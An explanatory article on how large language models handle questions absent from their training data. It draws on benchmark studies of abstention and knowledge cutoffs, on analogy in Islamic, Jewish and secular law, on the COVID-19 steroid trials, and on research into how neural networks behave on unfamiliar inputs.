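# How AI systems answer questions that have no precedent in their training data

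## What counts as a question with no precedent?

A question has no precedent for an AI system if its answer appears in none of the sources the system learned from, although related material may. This depends on the system, so a question that specialists answer routinely can be unprecedented for a chatbot. People now ask large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, questions they once took to a rabbi, a mufti (a scholar who gives opinions on Islamic law), a lawyer or a doctor. Most of these questions already have a written answer, and the model has learned from that text or a similar one. Some have never been answered in writing.

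### How a language model learns

Training begins with a very large collection of text and one task, predicting the next word. Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith (2023), in *Language Models*, illustrate the task with a sentence about the signing of the American Declaration of Independence that breaks off just before the year. Many continuations would be fluent, and a program that predicts text well has to favour 1776. The program does not pick a word directly. It assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that fix its behaviour, in many small steps, each of which makes the token that really came next a little more probable. In the notation of *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that maximise

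$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of texts, $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. Nothing in the formula refers to truth. A false sentence that occurs a thousand times pulls on the parameters far more than a true one that occurs once.

This first stage, pre-training, produces a model that continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers therefore fine-tune it on example instructions paired with good responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, receives a score for each, and shifts towards answers that score well. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) explains that the score can come from either a second model, trained on pairs of answers that people have ranked, or a fixed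 rule that compares the output with a reference answer. The fixed rule works only where a reference answer exists, so it gives the model practice only on questions that somebody has already solved.

The *training distribution* is the range and relative frequency of the examples a model learned from. An *out-of-distribution* input is unlike those examples. How often a subject appears in the training data also matters. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counted how many training documents mentioned the entities in a question and its answer, and found that accuracy rose with the count.

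### Four gaps that look alike from outside

A user who gets a bad answer to a new question usually cannot tell which of four things the model was missing. Each calls for a different response.

An answer may exist that the model lacks. For example, it might be in a responsum, a rabbi's written reply to a legal query, that a small press printed in 1890 and nobody has scanned. Rare diseases present a similar problem in medicine. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study in which open-source models missed about 60% of the rare diseases in its cases, even when the prompt contained the relevant signs. *Retrieval*, which means fetching documents and giving them to the model along with the question, helps in these cases. Without retrieval, a good response acknowledges the gap and points to where the answer probably is, such as a specialist library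 or a rare-disease registry.

A question can also lack precedent because its answer appeared after training ended. For example, a fatwa council (a body of Islamic jurists) may have ruled last month on a new medicine, perhaps reversing its earlier view. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta whose knowledge they date to about October 2023, whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed intervention. The European Union had made that level its limit in February 2024, but the model answered from older, laxer American standards and gave no hint that they might be out of date. A good response states when the model's knowledge ends and includes a search for anything newer.

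Newer training data do not fully solve this problem. Vietnam cut its 63 provinces to 34 on 1 July 2025, and *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 models on the change. At least 20 had learned of the reform, but 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone in at most 11% of plain questions about old addresses. Adding just a date to the question raised the figure, in the best case to 100%. A model can therefore have learned the current answer and still give the old one, and the same error could occur when a new ruling or guideline replaces an older one.

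A third possibility is that the answer follows from known rules that nobody has combined in writing. *Halakhah*, Jewish religious law, permits fish that have fins and scales, and it permits the roe of a permitted fish. If biologists describe a new species with fins and scales, its roe is permitted, though no book mentions it. Similarly, if the liver breaks down one drug with an enzyme that a second drug blocks, blood levels of the first drug should rise when a patient takes both, even if no journal has reported the pair. In both cases, the good response is to draw the conclusion and show the steps. The medical conclusion deserves less confidence, because the body has other enzymes and a deduction from mechanism can fail in a patient.

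Finally, there may be no rule or finding that settles the matter. The classical codes of halakhah regulate meat from animals, but when researchers first grew beef from cells in a laboratory, no rule in the codes determined whether it was meat. A doctor faces a similar problem when the only effective drug for a pregnant patient has never been given in pregnancy. A confident yes or no would misrepresent what is known, and "I don't know" alone is not much help to someone who has to act. A good response states that the question is open, sets out the nearest analogies and their limits, identifies the course that does less harm if it turns out wrong, and leaves the decision to whoever has the authority to make it.

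People often disagree about which of these last two situations a question falls into. One jurist may think the existing law of meat plainly covers cultured beef, so the answer can be deduced from it, while a colleague thinks the question is still open. If a model answers that "the rule is clear," its answer already favors the first jurist's view.

### Declining, inventing and being sure

*Abstention* means declining to answer because the evidence or knowledge is insufficient. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 20 datasets for testing when models abstain, uses the word broadly, to include caveats and partial answers. One of its examples is a dog owner who asks how much of a drug to give at 5 milligrams per kilogram without mentioning the dog's weight. *Refusal* means declining because the model treats the request as improper or outside its role. A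 chatbot that replies that it does not issue religious rulings has refused, whether or not it could have worked out the answer.

A *hallucination* is a fluent statement that is false or has no support in any source, such as a responsum that no one wrote, cited with a plausible author and page number. Serrano and colleagues trace hallucinations to the training task. In their account, the model stores which words tend to follow which, and when the prompt does not elicit a stored fact, the model produces a likely-sounding continuation instead. *Calibration* is agreement between how confident a system is and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated system attaches 80% confidence to a hundred answers, about eighty are correct.

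Some questions look unprecedented only because they contain a *false premise*, or wrong assumption. No source answers "Why does the Talmud forbid coffee?", because the rabbis of the Talmud lived centuries before coffee reached Jewish communities. The right response is to correct the assumption that the Talmud forbids it.

Declining to answer is more useful when the model gives the right reason. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, tested whether 18 models could distinguish questions that have no unique answer from questions that have one the model cannot reach. The first kind calls for clarification from the user, and the second for a search or another tool. The models were much better at identifying the first kind. On knowledge questions, Google's Gemini 3 Flash had an F1 score of 72 out of 100 for the first kind and 29 for the second. F1 combines how many cases a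 model catches with how often its label is right.

Extended reasoning did not reliably help, and sometimes it hurt. On mathematics, the version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B that reasons at length before answering was slightly more accurate than the version that does not, but it scored zero for recognising its own limits, while the other scored 85. Ren and colleagues suspect that training for strong reasoning leads a model to treat every question as if it must have a solution, and so to attribute its failures to the question. This conjecture fits the scores. If it is right, such a model would tend to mistake a question it cannot answer for one that nobody can answer.

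### Inside and outside the data

Researchers often ask whether a new input lies inside or outside the training data, using the mathematical terms *interpolation* and *extrapolation*. Suppose a doctor knows the right dose of a drug for children who weigh 20 and 40 kilograms. Estimating the dose at 30 kilograms is interpolation because that weight falls between the known cases, while estimating it for a 90-kilogram adult is extrapolation because that weight falls outside their range. Extrapolation seems riskier, since the relation between weight and dose may change somewhere past the last known point. The example does not show that language models are safe inside their training data and unsafe outside it.

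Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, challenged that conclusion by taking the usual definition literally. The *convex hull* of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages. For points on a line, it is the segment between the two outermost points, and for points on a flat sheet, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Interpolation means handling a point inside the hull or on its edge, and extrapolation means handling one outside it.

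With one measurement, a new patient falls outside the hull only by being, say, taller or shorter than everyone on file. With hundreds of measurements there are endless ways to weight and add them up, and she needs to be the most extreme on just one such combination to fall outside. She almost certainly will be. The paper uses a theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points spread evenly through a ball of $d$ dimensions. As $d$ grows, the chance that a new point lies in the hull of $N$ earlier ones tends to

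$$1 \ \text{ if } N > \frac{2^{d/2}}{d}, \qquad 0 \ \text{ if } N < \frac{2^{d/2}}{d}.$$

At 100 dimensions the threshold is already about 11 trillion examples, and it multiplies by roughly a thousand with every 20 dimensions more.

Real data behaved the same way. Balestriero and colleagues took a trained image network's internal representations of photographs and kept a small random subset of the 512 dimensions. With 10 dimensions, 90% of the test photographs lay inside the hull of the training set. With 20, 26% did, and with 30, only 1%. Yet such networks classify new photographs well. If nearly every input is outside the hull, including the easy ones, being outside cannot be what makes an input hard. Balestriero and colleagues end by calling for a geometric definition that tracks performance.

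Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that earlier work had measured in the wrong space. He compressed the last internal layer of small image networks from 128 numbers to 8 or even 4, with almost no loss of accuracy, and found that the great majority of test images then fell inside the convex hull of the training data. He also found that closeness to individual training examples predicted accuracy better than being inside the hull did. His networks classified handwritten digits and tiny photographs, which is very different from what a chatbot does. Still, the exchange makes the hull a less useful measure, because the result can change with the choice of coordinates and is a weak guide to whether the answer will be right.

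Closeness is also hard to judge when the input is language. "A fish with scales" and "a fish without scales" differ by a few letters but get opposite rulings. "Outside the data" should measure how far a question is from the training data in the respects that decide the answer, and whether training supplied a rule that covers that distance. There is no agreed way to compute this for a large language model. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) illustrates the distinction with short strings. If a model is trained on the string APPL, a test on PALP rearranges familiar letters, while a test on APPY introduces a new one. The question about the new fish's roe is more like PALP, since it combines familiar elements in a new way.

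Classifying cultured beef may require what Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, calls *hyperpolation*, which is estimating what happens when something changes that was the same in all known cases and that nobody thought to vary. This is different from both interpolation and extrapolation. In the case of beef, the meat had always come from an animal's body. The simplest approach is to ignore the new dimension and treat the new case like its nearest neighbour, which here means ruling that cultured beef is beef. Ord argues that one can sometimes do better by finding a simpler whole of which the known cases are a slice, as someone who sees a curved patch of lamplight on a wall can infer the cone of light that fills the room. However, infinitely many extensions fit the data, so choosing among them requires a preference, such as one for simplicity, and jurists do not all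 share the same preferences.

### Proving that a question is new

Judging whether a question is new to a model requires knowing what the model has already seen. Usually only the developer could know this, and the developers of the leading models keep most of their training data secret. Every claim that a model answered something new is therefore open to doubt because of possible *contamination*, the presence of test questions in training data. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, report that every major model they had tried showed detailed knowledge of standard test datasets from Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests. They propose treating a test as leaked from the moment anyone posts it online or sends it to a model over a network. They worked at Kaggle, which runs the kind of contest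 they recommend as the remedy, but the rule makes sense without the contests.

Testers have a few ways around the secrecy, the most common of which is to write questions after the model's *cutoff*, the date at which its training data end. But the cutoff is hard to determine. Pęzik and colleagues put 1,713 questions about news events to many models and looked for the date at which the answers got abruptly worse. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the drop came in September 2023, though the declared cutoff was July 2024 and the model's own answer was September 2021. Claude Sonnet 4 showed two drops almost two years apart. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge can also extend some months past the stated date, which does more damage to a test of novelty. The release date is a safer bound, provided that nobody has since updated the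 model's standing instructions or connected it to a search engine. Even then, a recent date proves only that the wording is recent, since a twelfth-century jurist may have answered the same question in full.

Researchers can also alter a familiar question so that the memorised answer becomes wrong, as some have done with medical exams. A drop in accuracy then suggests that the model relied on memory, unless the change also made the question harder. Other tests are kept private. Some reasoning contests, for example, use unpublished puzzles. Outsiders cannot inspect private test sets, and under Sculley and colleagues' rule, the sets stop being private the first time a tester sends them to a company's model.

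Researchers who want to be sure that test material is new to a model can train a small model themselves. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), which acknowledges how hard it is to define out-of-distribution data for models trained on vast collections of text, used simple machine-written stories that should contain no typing errors, then added errors to the test passages. Such errors are almost certainly new to the model, but the model is much simpler than the AI systems most people use.

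None of these methods gives the tester a correct answer to grade against. For a rare fact, a recent ruling or a deduction, the tester can know the right answer and keep it from the model. When no rule settles the question, the tester has to judge whether the model recognised it as open and how well it argued from there.

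## How do jurists and doctors decide when no source covers the case?

Judging how well a model argues about an open question requires some idea of what a good argument looks like. Jurists and doctors were answering such questions long before computers existed, and they have explicit methods for doing so. Most of these methods start from an earlier case that resembles the new one. Traditions differ over which resemblances count and what to presume when no earlier case is similar enough. Doctors can often run an experiment afterwards to find out whether they were right, which jurists cannot do.

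### Analogy in Islamic law

Islamic law rests first on the Qur'an and then on the Sunna, the example of the Prophet Muhammad, which Muslims know from reports of his words and deeds (hadith). Neither mentions most of what people now ask about. The classic justification for ruling on such questions is a report about Mu'adh ibn Jabal, whom Muhammad sent to Yemen as a judge. When Muhammad asked how he would decide cases, Mu'adh said he would follow the Book of God, then the Sunna if he found nothing there, and if neither covered the case, he would exert his own judgement and spare no effort. Muhammad praised God for this answer. The ninth-century collections of Abu Dawud and al-Tirmidhi include the report. Al-Tirmidhi noted a break in its chain of transmitters, and the eleventh-century jurist Ibn Hazm rejected it, but many jurists relied on it anyway.

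Al-Bukhari, whose hadith collection Sunnis rank above any other, rejected analogy. In his view, when people asked Muhammad about something on which he had received no revelation, he said he did not know or stayed silent until a revelation came. Other critics warned that analogy would leave each jurist with his own law. Most Sunni jurists eventually accepted analogy, while those of Twelver Shi'ism, the largest Shi'a branch, still reject it.

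The main tool for Mu'adh's last step is *qiyas*, which extends a ruling to a new case that shares the reason for the original ruling. It has four parts. Suppose a chemist makes a new drug that contains no alcohol but makes people drunk. The original case is grape wine, which the Qur'an forbids, and the new case is the drug. The shared reason, or *'illa*, is that both intoxicate. The ruling, prohibition, therefore also applies to the drug.

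The hard part is identifying the *'illa*, the feature on which the ruling depends. Wine intoxicates, but it is also a fermented liquid made from grapes, and the jurist has to show that the ban doesn't depend on those other features. One method is to list the candidates and eliminate those that fail. Vinegar is also a fermented liquid made from grapes, and it is lawful, so those features cannot be the reason. Jurists also check whether the ruling changes with the feature. Grape juice is lawful when fresh, unlawful once it intoxicates, and lawful again after it turns to vinegar. Both methods resemble the way a scientist isolates a cause, with rulings as the data. The wording of the source can also help, as when the verse after the Qur'an's ban on wine mentions enmity and neglect of prayer, which are effects of drunkenness.

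Jurists have disagreed about what the Qur'anic word *khamr* (wine) covers. Abu Hanifa, the eighth-century founder of the Hanafi school, applied it only to certain drinks, chiefly fermented grape juice, and held that other drinks were unlawful only in an amount that intoxicates. The other Sunni schools forbid even a sip of any intoxicating drink, citing a hadith that every intoxicant is *khamr*. They need no analogy to forbid beer, because a text already covers it. How a jurist reads *khamr* therefore determines whether the new drug requires an analogy or only the application of an existing rule.

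The choice of reason matters more in a hadith about trade. It requires people who exchange gold, silver, wheat, barley, dates or salt for the same good to hand over equal amounts on the spot. Hanafi jurists thought the rule covered these goods because people sell them by weight or volume. Shafi'i jurists thought it covered them because they are either money or food, and Maliki jurists narrowed food to staples that keep. Trading one kilo of iron for two therefore breaks the rule for Hanafis but not for the others. Trading one kilo of apples for two breaks it for Shafi'is but not for Malikis. The Zahiris, a literalist school, limited the rule to the six goods. All of these theories fit the six original cases and disagree only about new ones. Ord's point that infinitely many extensions fit the same data applies here too.

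Jurists usually also want a reason that anyone can observe. Travellers may shorten their prayers, presumably to spare them hardship, but hardship is difficult to measure, so jurists base the ruling on travel instead. This allows a passenger in a comfortable seat to shorten his prayers, but not a bricklayer working near his home in the August heat. Jurists accept the odd result because the rule is predictable.

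Islamic law limits who may draw an analogy and when. Omran, Hassan and Hassan explain in *Artificial Reasoning and Islamic Law* (2026) that jurists first ask whether the evidence is certain or only probable, in both its transmission and its meaning. If it is certain, they have no room to interpret it. Hanafis sometimes prefer an analogy over a hadith with a single line of transmission, whereas Hanbalis use analogy only where the texts give no guidance. In the modern jurist Wahba al-Zuhayli's ranking, a "restricted" jurist may extend his school's reasoning to areas it never addressed, but a lower-ranked one who issues fatwas from existing rulings may not build new analogies. Al-Nawawi, in the thirteenth century, held that even a master of legal theory should not issue fatwas without practical experience, because he might misunderstand the incident in front of him. A mufti must also find out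 what is customary where the questioner lives. Omran and colleagues think that language models cannot do this reliably, and find them weak at identifying the *'illa*, the reason behind a ruling.

### New readings in Jewish law

Rabbis also compare one matter to another, and they call a new insight into the law a *hiddush*. It may be a distinction nobody had drawn before, or a reading that applies an old text to something its authors never saw.

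The use of electric switches on the Sabbath is a good example. The Mishnah, a law collection from about 200 CE, lists 39 kinds of work that Jews may not do on the Sabbath, and none of them involves electricity. The incandescent bulb was fairly easy to classify because Maimonides had ruled in the twelfth century that heating iron to temper it is a form of kindling, and a bulb's filament is also metal heated until it glows. A fan has no glowing filament, so this ruling did not cover it. Rabbi Yitzchak Schmelkes, writing in the late nineteenth century, compared starting a current to putting scent into a garment, which the Talmud forbids on festivals because it creates something new. Rabbi Avraham Yeshaya Karelitz, known as the Hazon Ish, later argued that closing a circuit is a kind of building, since it turns dead wires into a working whole. Rabbi Shlomo Zalman Auerbach objected that a switch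 is more like a door, which people open and close without building anything. He found neither the scent analogy nor the building analogy convincing, but he still told people not to use switches on the Sabbath because observant Jews already avoided them.

These rabbis largely agreed about what to do, but for different reasons. Those reasons determine how a rabbi should treat the next device, and whether he should be strict or lenient if he is unsure about it.

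### Where the rules run out

Judges in secular courts use analogy in much the same way, under the maxim that where the reason is the same, the law is the same. The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained in *The Concept of Law* (1961) why they cannot avoid it. In his example, a rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers a car, but may or may not cover a child's electric toy car. Hart called this uncertainty the *open texture* of law. People who write rules cannot foresee every combination of facts, so they have not decided what they would want in the cases they missed. Whoever banned vehicles wanted a quiet park, but never weighed quiet against the pleasure of children in toy cars. Hart thought that existing law does not settle such a case, so the judge has to choose and thereby makes a small piece of new law.

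Ronald Dworkin, who succeeded Hart at Oxford, argued that the law supplies an answer even in cases its rules don't settle. One of his examples was *Riggs v. Palmer* (New York, 1889). Elmer Palmer had poisoned his grandfather to inherit under the old man's will, and the statute on wills had no exception for murderers. The court denied him the inheritance anyway, on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong. Dworkin took this to show that the law includes principles as well as rules, and that principles bind judges in hard cases. An ideal judge, whom he named Hercules, would look for the principles that fit past decisions and give them the best moral justification. The answer that followed from those principles would be the right one, even if the parties could not have known it beforehand.

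One objection is that good lawyers who know all the facts and precedents still disagree about such cases. Dworkin answered that a claim can be true even if nobody can prove it to everyone's satisfaction. In a postscript published posthumously in 1994, Hart accepted that judges look for principles in the existing law, but thought that different principles often support competing analogies, and that the judge then has to choose as a conscientious lawmaker would. It is hard to see what evidence could settle this disagreement. On either view, though, a judge who said that the park rule plainly covered the toy car would have skipped the reasoning that the case requires.

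Lawyers call a judge's declaration that the law has no answer a *non liquet*, Latin for "it is not clear". Roman judges could make one when the facts were unclear. Aulus Gellius, a second-century writer, once had to decide whether a man of bad character owed money to a man of good character who had no documents or witnesses. He swore that the matter was not clear to him, which freed him from the case. Modern codes usually forbid this when the gap is in the law. Under article 4 of the French Civil Code, a judge who refuses to decide because the law is silent or obscure can face prosecution. Under the Swiss Civil Code, a judge who finds neither statute nor custom decides by the rule he would make as a legislator.

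The International Court of Justice came close to a *non liquet*, a finding that the law is too unclear to give an answer, in 1996, after the United Nations General Assembly asked it whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The judges found no specific authorisation and no complete ban. They advised that using the weapons would generally be unlawful, but that they could not reach a definite conclusion about their use by a state whose survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this point, and the president's casting vote carried it. Judge Rosalyn Higgins dissented, partly because she thought the court should not declare the law unclear. No state was waiting for a verdict, which presumably made it easier to leave the question open.

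### What silence means

A *default rule* is a presumption that applies when no source settles the matter, and one such rule might have answered the nuclear question. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the court's predecessor held that restrictions on the independence of states cannot be presumed. Many lawyers take this to mean that states may do whatever international law does not forbid. Criminal courts in most countries apply a similar default in favour of the accused. Even a judge who agrees that new conduct is just like an existing crime must acquit if no law made it criminal at the time.

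Most Muslim jurists presume that things and ordinary dealings are permitted until evidence shows otherwise. For acts of worship, they reverse the presumption. A fruit unknown to the early Muslims is lawful because no text forbids it, while a sixth daily prayer is not a valid obligation because no text prescribes it. Jurists therefore often argue about which category a thing belongs to. A loudspeaker for the call to prayer can be classed as a tool, which is presumed permitted, or as an addition to worship, which is not.

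Muslim jurists also presume that a known state continues until there is evidence that it has ended. Omran and colleagues list this presumption among the founding principles of legal reasoning. For example, someone who washed for prayer and wonders whether he has since lost his purity still counts as pure.

In halakhah the default depends on where the rule comes from. If the doubt concerns biblical law, the answer is strict, and if it concerns a rule that the rabbis added, the answer is lenient. Someone who cannot remember whether he said grace after a full meal says it again, because the Torah commands it, but if he is unsure whether he said the blessing before an apple, he does not repeat it, because the rabbis instituted that one. The Talmud applies the same principle when two sages of equal standing disagree. Maimonides thought the duty to be strict was itself a rabbinic addition, while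 Rabbi Shlomo ibn Aderet, a century later, thought it was biblical.

Switching on an electric fan closes a circuit. If the Hazon Ish was right that closing a circuit is building, the ban is biblical, and a doubt about a new device counts against using it. If Schmelkes was right, the ban is rabbinic, and the same doubt counts in favour of using it.

The Mishnah also records an argument about whether silence is evidence. Rabbi Hanina, a deputy high priest, recalled that he had never seen a hide taken out of the Temple for burning. Rabbi Akiva inferred that priests could use the hide of a firstborn animal even if the animal was found, after flaying, to have had a fatal defect. The Sages replied that "we have not seen it" is no proof. The same caution applies to language models. If no text in a model's training data forbids something, it may be permitted, forbidden, or not yet considered by anyone,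 and the model cannot infer which without information about the default in force.

### From mechanism to trial

In medicine, the default is that regulators keep a new drug off the market until there is evidence that it works and is safe enough. This doesn't help a doctor much when the drug is already available and the disease is new, because withholding the drug is also a decision, and the patient may die as a result.

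A doctor in this position can reason from mechanism (how the body and the drug work), but this sometimes goes badly wrong. After a heart attack, extra heartbeats are a warning sign of sudden death, and in the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs to suppress them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared two of these drugs with placebo. The drugs did suppress the extra beats, but 63 of the 755 patients who took them died, against 26 of 743 on placebo.

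A single success can mislead too. In 2004, doctors in Wisconsin put an unvaccinated 15-year-old with rabies into an artificial coma, and she survived a disease that kills nearly everyone who develops symptoms. Other doctors copied the treatment, but most of their patients died. Doctors may also reason from similar diseases, the medical counterpart of *qiyas*, as they had to do quickly with Covid-19 in early 2020.

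Corticosteroids are cheap drugs that reduce inflammation. Patients with the new coronavirus had badly inflamed lungs, but nobody had tested steroids in this disease. On 28 January 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) published its first clinical guidance, *Clinical management of severe acute respiratory infection*, which it adapted from its advice on MERS, a lung disease caused by a related coronavirus. WHO advised against routine steroids, largely because of experience with influenza and MERS, according to *Current evidence for directed and supportive investigational therapies against COVID-19*.

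Ten days later, Russell, Millar and Baillie (2020) argued in detail for caution in *Clinical evidence does not support corticosteroid treatment for 2019-nCoV lung injury*. Steroids reduce inflammation in the lungs but also hinder the body in clearing the virus, so they looked at evidence from the most similar diseases. In a study of 309 critically ill MERS patients, those on steroids took longer to clear the virus and were no less likely to die, after adjustment for other differences. For SARS, the coronavirus disease of 2003, they found four studies with conclusive data, and all four pointed to harm. In ten influenza studies with 6,548 patients, those on steroids had a 75% higher risk of death.

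Russell and colleagues also considered two analogies that favoured steroids, and rejected both. Doctors had tried the drugs for severe lung failure in general, but most patients in those trials had lung failure from other causes. They also used them in septic shock, but that mostly comes from bacteria. Russell and colleagues concluded that there was "no unique reason" to expect a benefit in the new disease, and that doctors should give steroids only within a clinical trial.

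Other specialists disagreed at once. *On the use of corticosteroids for 2019-nCoV pneumonia* (Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness, 2020) summarises a reply in which Shang and colleagues pointed out that doctors tend to give steroids to the sickest patients, more of whom would die even if the drug did nothing. They also thought that the four SARS studies were not definitive. The only randomised trial among them had 16 patients and measured virus in the blood. *Corticosteroid use in viral pneumonia* reports that the review behind these figures covered 29 SARS studies, of which 25 were inconclusive and four found possible harm. Chinese guidance recommended steroids for severe cases, many other guidelines advised against them, and some hospitals gave them to half their patients.

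Both sides contributed to the trial that settled the matter. Peter Horby, who had helped with the reply by Shang and colleagues, co-led RECOVERY, a British trial of several treatments at 176 hospital organisations, and Baillie sat on its writing committee. The trial randomly assigned 2,104 patients to dexamethasone, a steroid, at 6 milligrams a day for up to ten days, and 4,321 to usual care (Horby, Lim and colleagues, 2021). Doctors left a patient out of the comparison if they felt sure that the patient did or did not need the drug. The main outcome was death within 28 days.

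| Support when the patient entered | Died on dexamethasone | Died on usual care | Rate ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical ventilation | 29.3% | 41.4% | 0.64 (0.51 to 0.81) |
| Oxygen only | 23.3% | 26.2% | 0.82 (0.72 to 0.94) |
| No oxygen | 17.8% | 14.0% | 1.19 (0.92 to 1.55) |
| All patients | 22.9% | 25.7% | 0.83 (0.75 to 0.93) |

A rate ratio below 1 favours the drug. After adjustment for age, dexamethasone prevented about one death for every eight patients on a ventilator and one for every 24 on oxygen alone. Among patients who needed no oxygen, it gave no benefit and may have done harm, though the confidence interval includes 1, so chance could explain the difference. The committee monitoring the data had seen this pattern by 28 May. *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial* reports that the committee wanted complete follow-up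 before anyone announced a result. The investigators announced the findings on 16 June 2020, and British hospitals adopted the treatment the same day.

The analogy had therefore failed for the patients most likely to die. One reason was that the older evidence was too weak to show that steroids harmed people with SARS or influenza. A jurist would say that the ruling in the original case had never been established. The diseases may also differ in an important way. In SARS the virus multiplies fastest in the second week, whereas in COVID-19 it seems to peak early. By the time a COVID-19 patient needs a ventilator, inflammation may be causing most of the damage. Horby and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and their trial took no measurements of the virus that could confirm it. *Corticosteroid treatment of patients with coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID‐19)* had suggested that steroids failed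 in SARS and MERS because most of the patients were critically ill and perhaps too sick to be helped. That was also a reasonable guess, but in COVID-19 the critically ill benefited most.

The dose also differed. RECOVERY's daily dose equals 150 milligrams of hydrocortisone by the conversion Russell and colleagues used, half the median in the MERS study. A full ten-day course comes to 1,500 milligrams, whereas in one of the four SARS studies even the patients who did not develop psychosis had received about 6,800. *Higher dose corticosteroids in hospitalised COVID-19 patients requiring ventilatory support (RECOVERY)* notes that when RECOVERY later tried higher doses, they harmed patients who were short of oxygen but not on ventilatory support.

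One case cannot show how often medical analogies fail, and the early caution about steroids was defensible. It may have protected patients who needed no oxygen, and it made an exception for trials. In the University of Edinburgh's *Steroids could do more harm than good in treating coronavirus* (2020), Baillie said that any use of steroids should be in a trial, to find out whether they helped or harmed. The advice was wrong about ventilated patients, but a trial was the right way to discover the mistake.

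Doctors now face the reverse question of whether dexamethasone, which saves people with severe COVID-19, might also save people with severe influenza. Horby and colleagues warned against assuming that it would help in viral diseases that run a different course. The RECOVERY trial's *Information on dexamethasone for influenza* (2025) describes the drug's role in influenza as uncertain and calls for a large randomised trial. RECOVERY is running one, and its monitoring committee reported in a letter (2026) that the dexamethasone comparison included 571 influenza patients by 11 May.

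## What happens inside a model when a question is unfamiliar?

Judges and doctors usually notice when a case is new, and they can slow down or ask a colleague. A neural network, the kind of program behind every large language model, has no separate step for noticing unfamiliar inputs. It runs the same arithmetic on them as on familiar ones and always produces an output. Researchers first found a pattern in the outputs for unfamiliar inputs by studying image classifiers. In language models, they have also found internal signals that track how familiar a name is and can influence whether the model answers or declines.

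### Reversion to a constant

Many researchers expected networks to behave erratically on unfamiliar inputs and to be confidently wrong. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found something more orderly. As inputs moved away from the training data, the outputs often drifted towards one fixed prediction, a tendency called *reversion to a constant*. The constant was usually close to the best prediction the network could make without seeing the input:

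$$c^* = \arg\min_{c}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}(c, y_i)$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, $y_i$ is the correct answer to example $i$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, the penalty that training is designed to reduce. The constant $c^*$ is the single answer that would produce the lowest average loss if the network gave it for every example.

The best constant output $c$ depends on the penalty. With squared error, the penalty is $(c - y_i)^2$ for each correct answer $y_i$, and the average penalty is smallest when $c$ is the mean of the correct answers. A network that estimates people's ages would drift towards the average age in its training set. With cross-entropy, the usual penalty for classifiers and language models, the network gives each possible answer a probability. The penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer, and the best constant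 output is each answer's frequency in the training data.

In an invented example, a developer trains a classifier on 1,000 answered questions of religious law. The answer is "forbidden" for 600 of them, "permitted" for 250 and "ask a scholar" for 150. A fully reverted classifier outputs 60%, 25% and 15%, whatever the question, and its average penalty on the training set is 0.94. The average penalty would be 1.10 if it gave the three answers equal probabilities, and 1.26 if it gave 90% to "forbidden" and 5% to each of the others.

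The program still has to turn these probabilities into one answer. If it picks at random in proportion to them, about 60 of every 100 unfamiliar questions get the answer "forbidden". If it always picks the likeliest answer, all 100 do. The 60% came from the mix of answers in the training set and contains no information about any of the new questions, but the person asking sees only the word "forbidden". If a competent jurist would have forbidden 30 of the 100, the classifier is right 30 times. (Chatbots may also forbid things for quite different reasons, such as training that rewards caution.)

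Kang and colleagues looked for this drift in eight datasets, seven of images and one of text. They trained some networks on photographs and tested them on sketches of the same objects. They trained others on skin images and tested them on images of patients from a different country. To measure how unfamiliar the new inputs were, they trained a separate small classifier to tell them apart from the training inputs. The more easily it could do so, the closer the main network's outputs were to the constant. The pattern held for three kinds of penalty and two network designs, including the transformer, which language models use.

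The evidence from text is thin, though. It comes from Amazon reviews by users who were not in the training data, and the researchers kept only the reviews that the network had misclassified, to make the shift larger. Classifiers tend to give less confident outputs when they are wrong, so this selection alone could have moved the outputs towards the constant.

Each layer of a network multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights and adds fixed numbers called biases. The proposed cause is that training makes the weights respond mainly to a few patterns that the training inputs share. An unfamiliar input matches those patterns less well, so the part of the signal that depends on the input shrinks as it passes through the layers, while the biases stay the same. By the end, the biases make up most of the output. Kang and colleagues measured this shrinking in networks that classify digits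 and photographs. They also calculated what these networks would output if the signal at a late layer were zero, and the result was close to $c^*$.

Networks that predict both a value and their own margin of error predicted a larger margin on unfamiliar inputs, as the constant requires. This suggests that the networks were not just producing smaller numbers in general.

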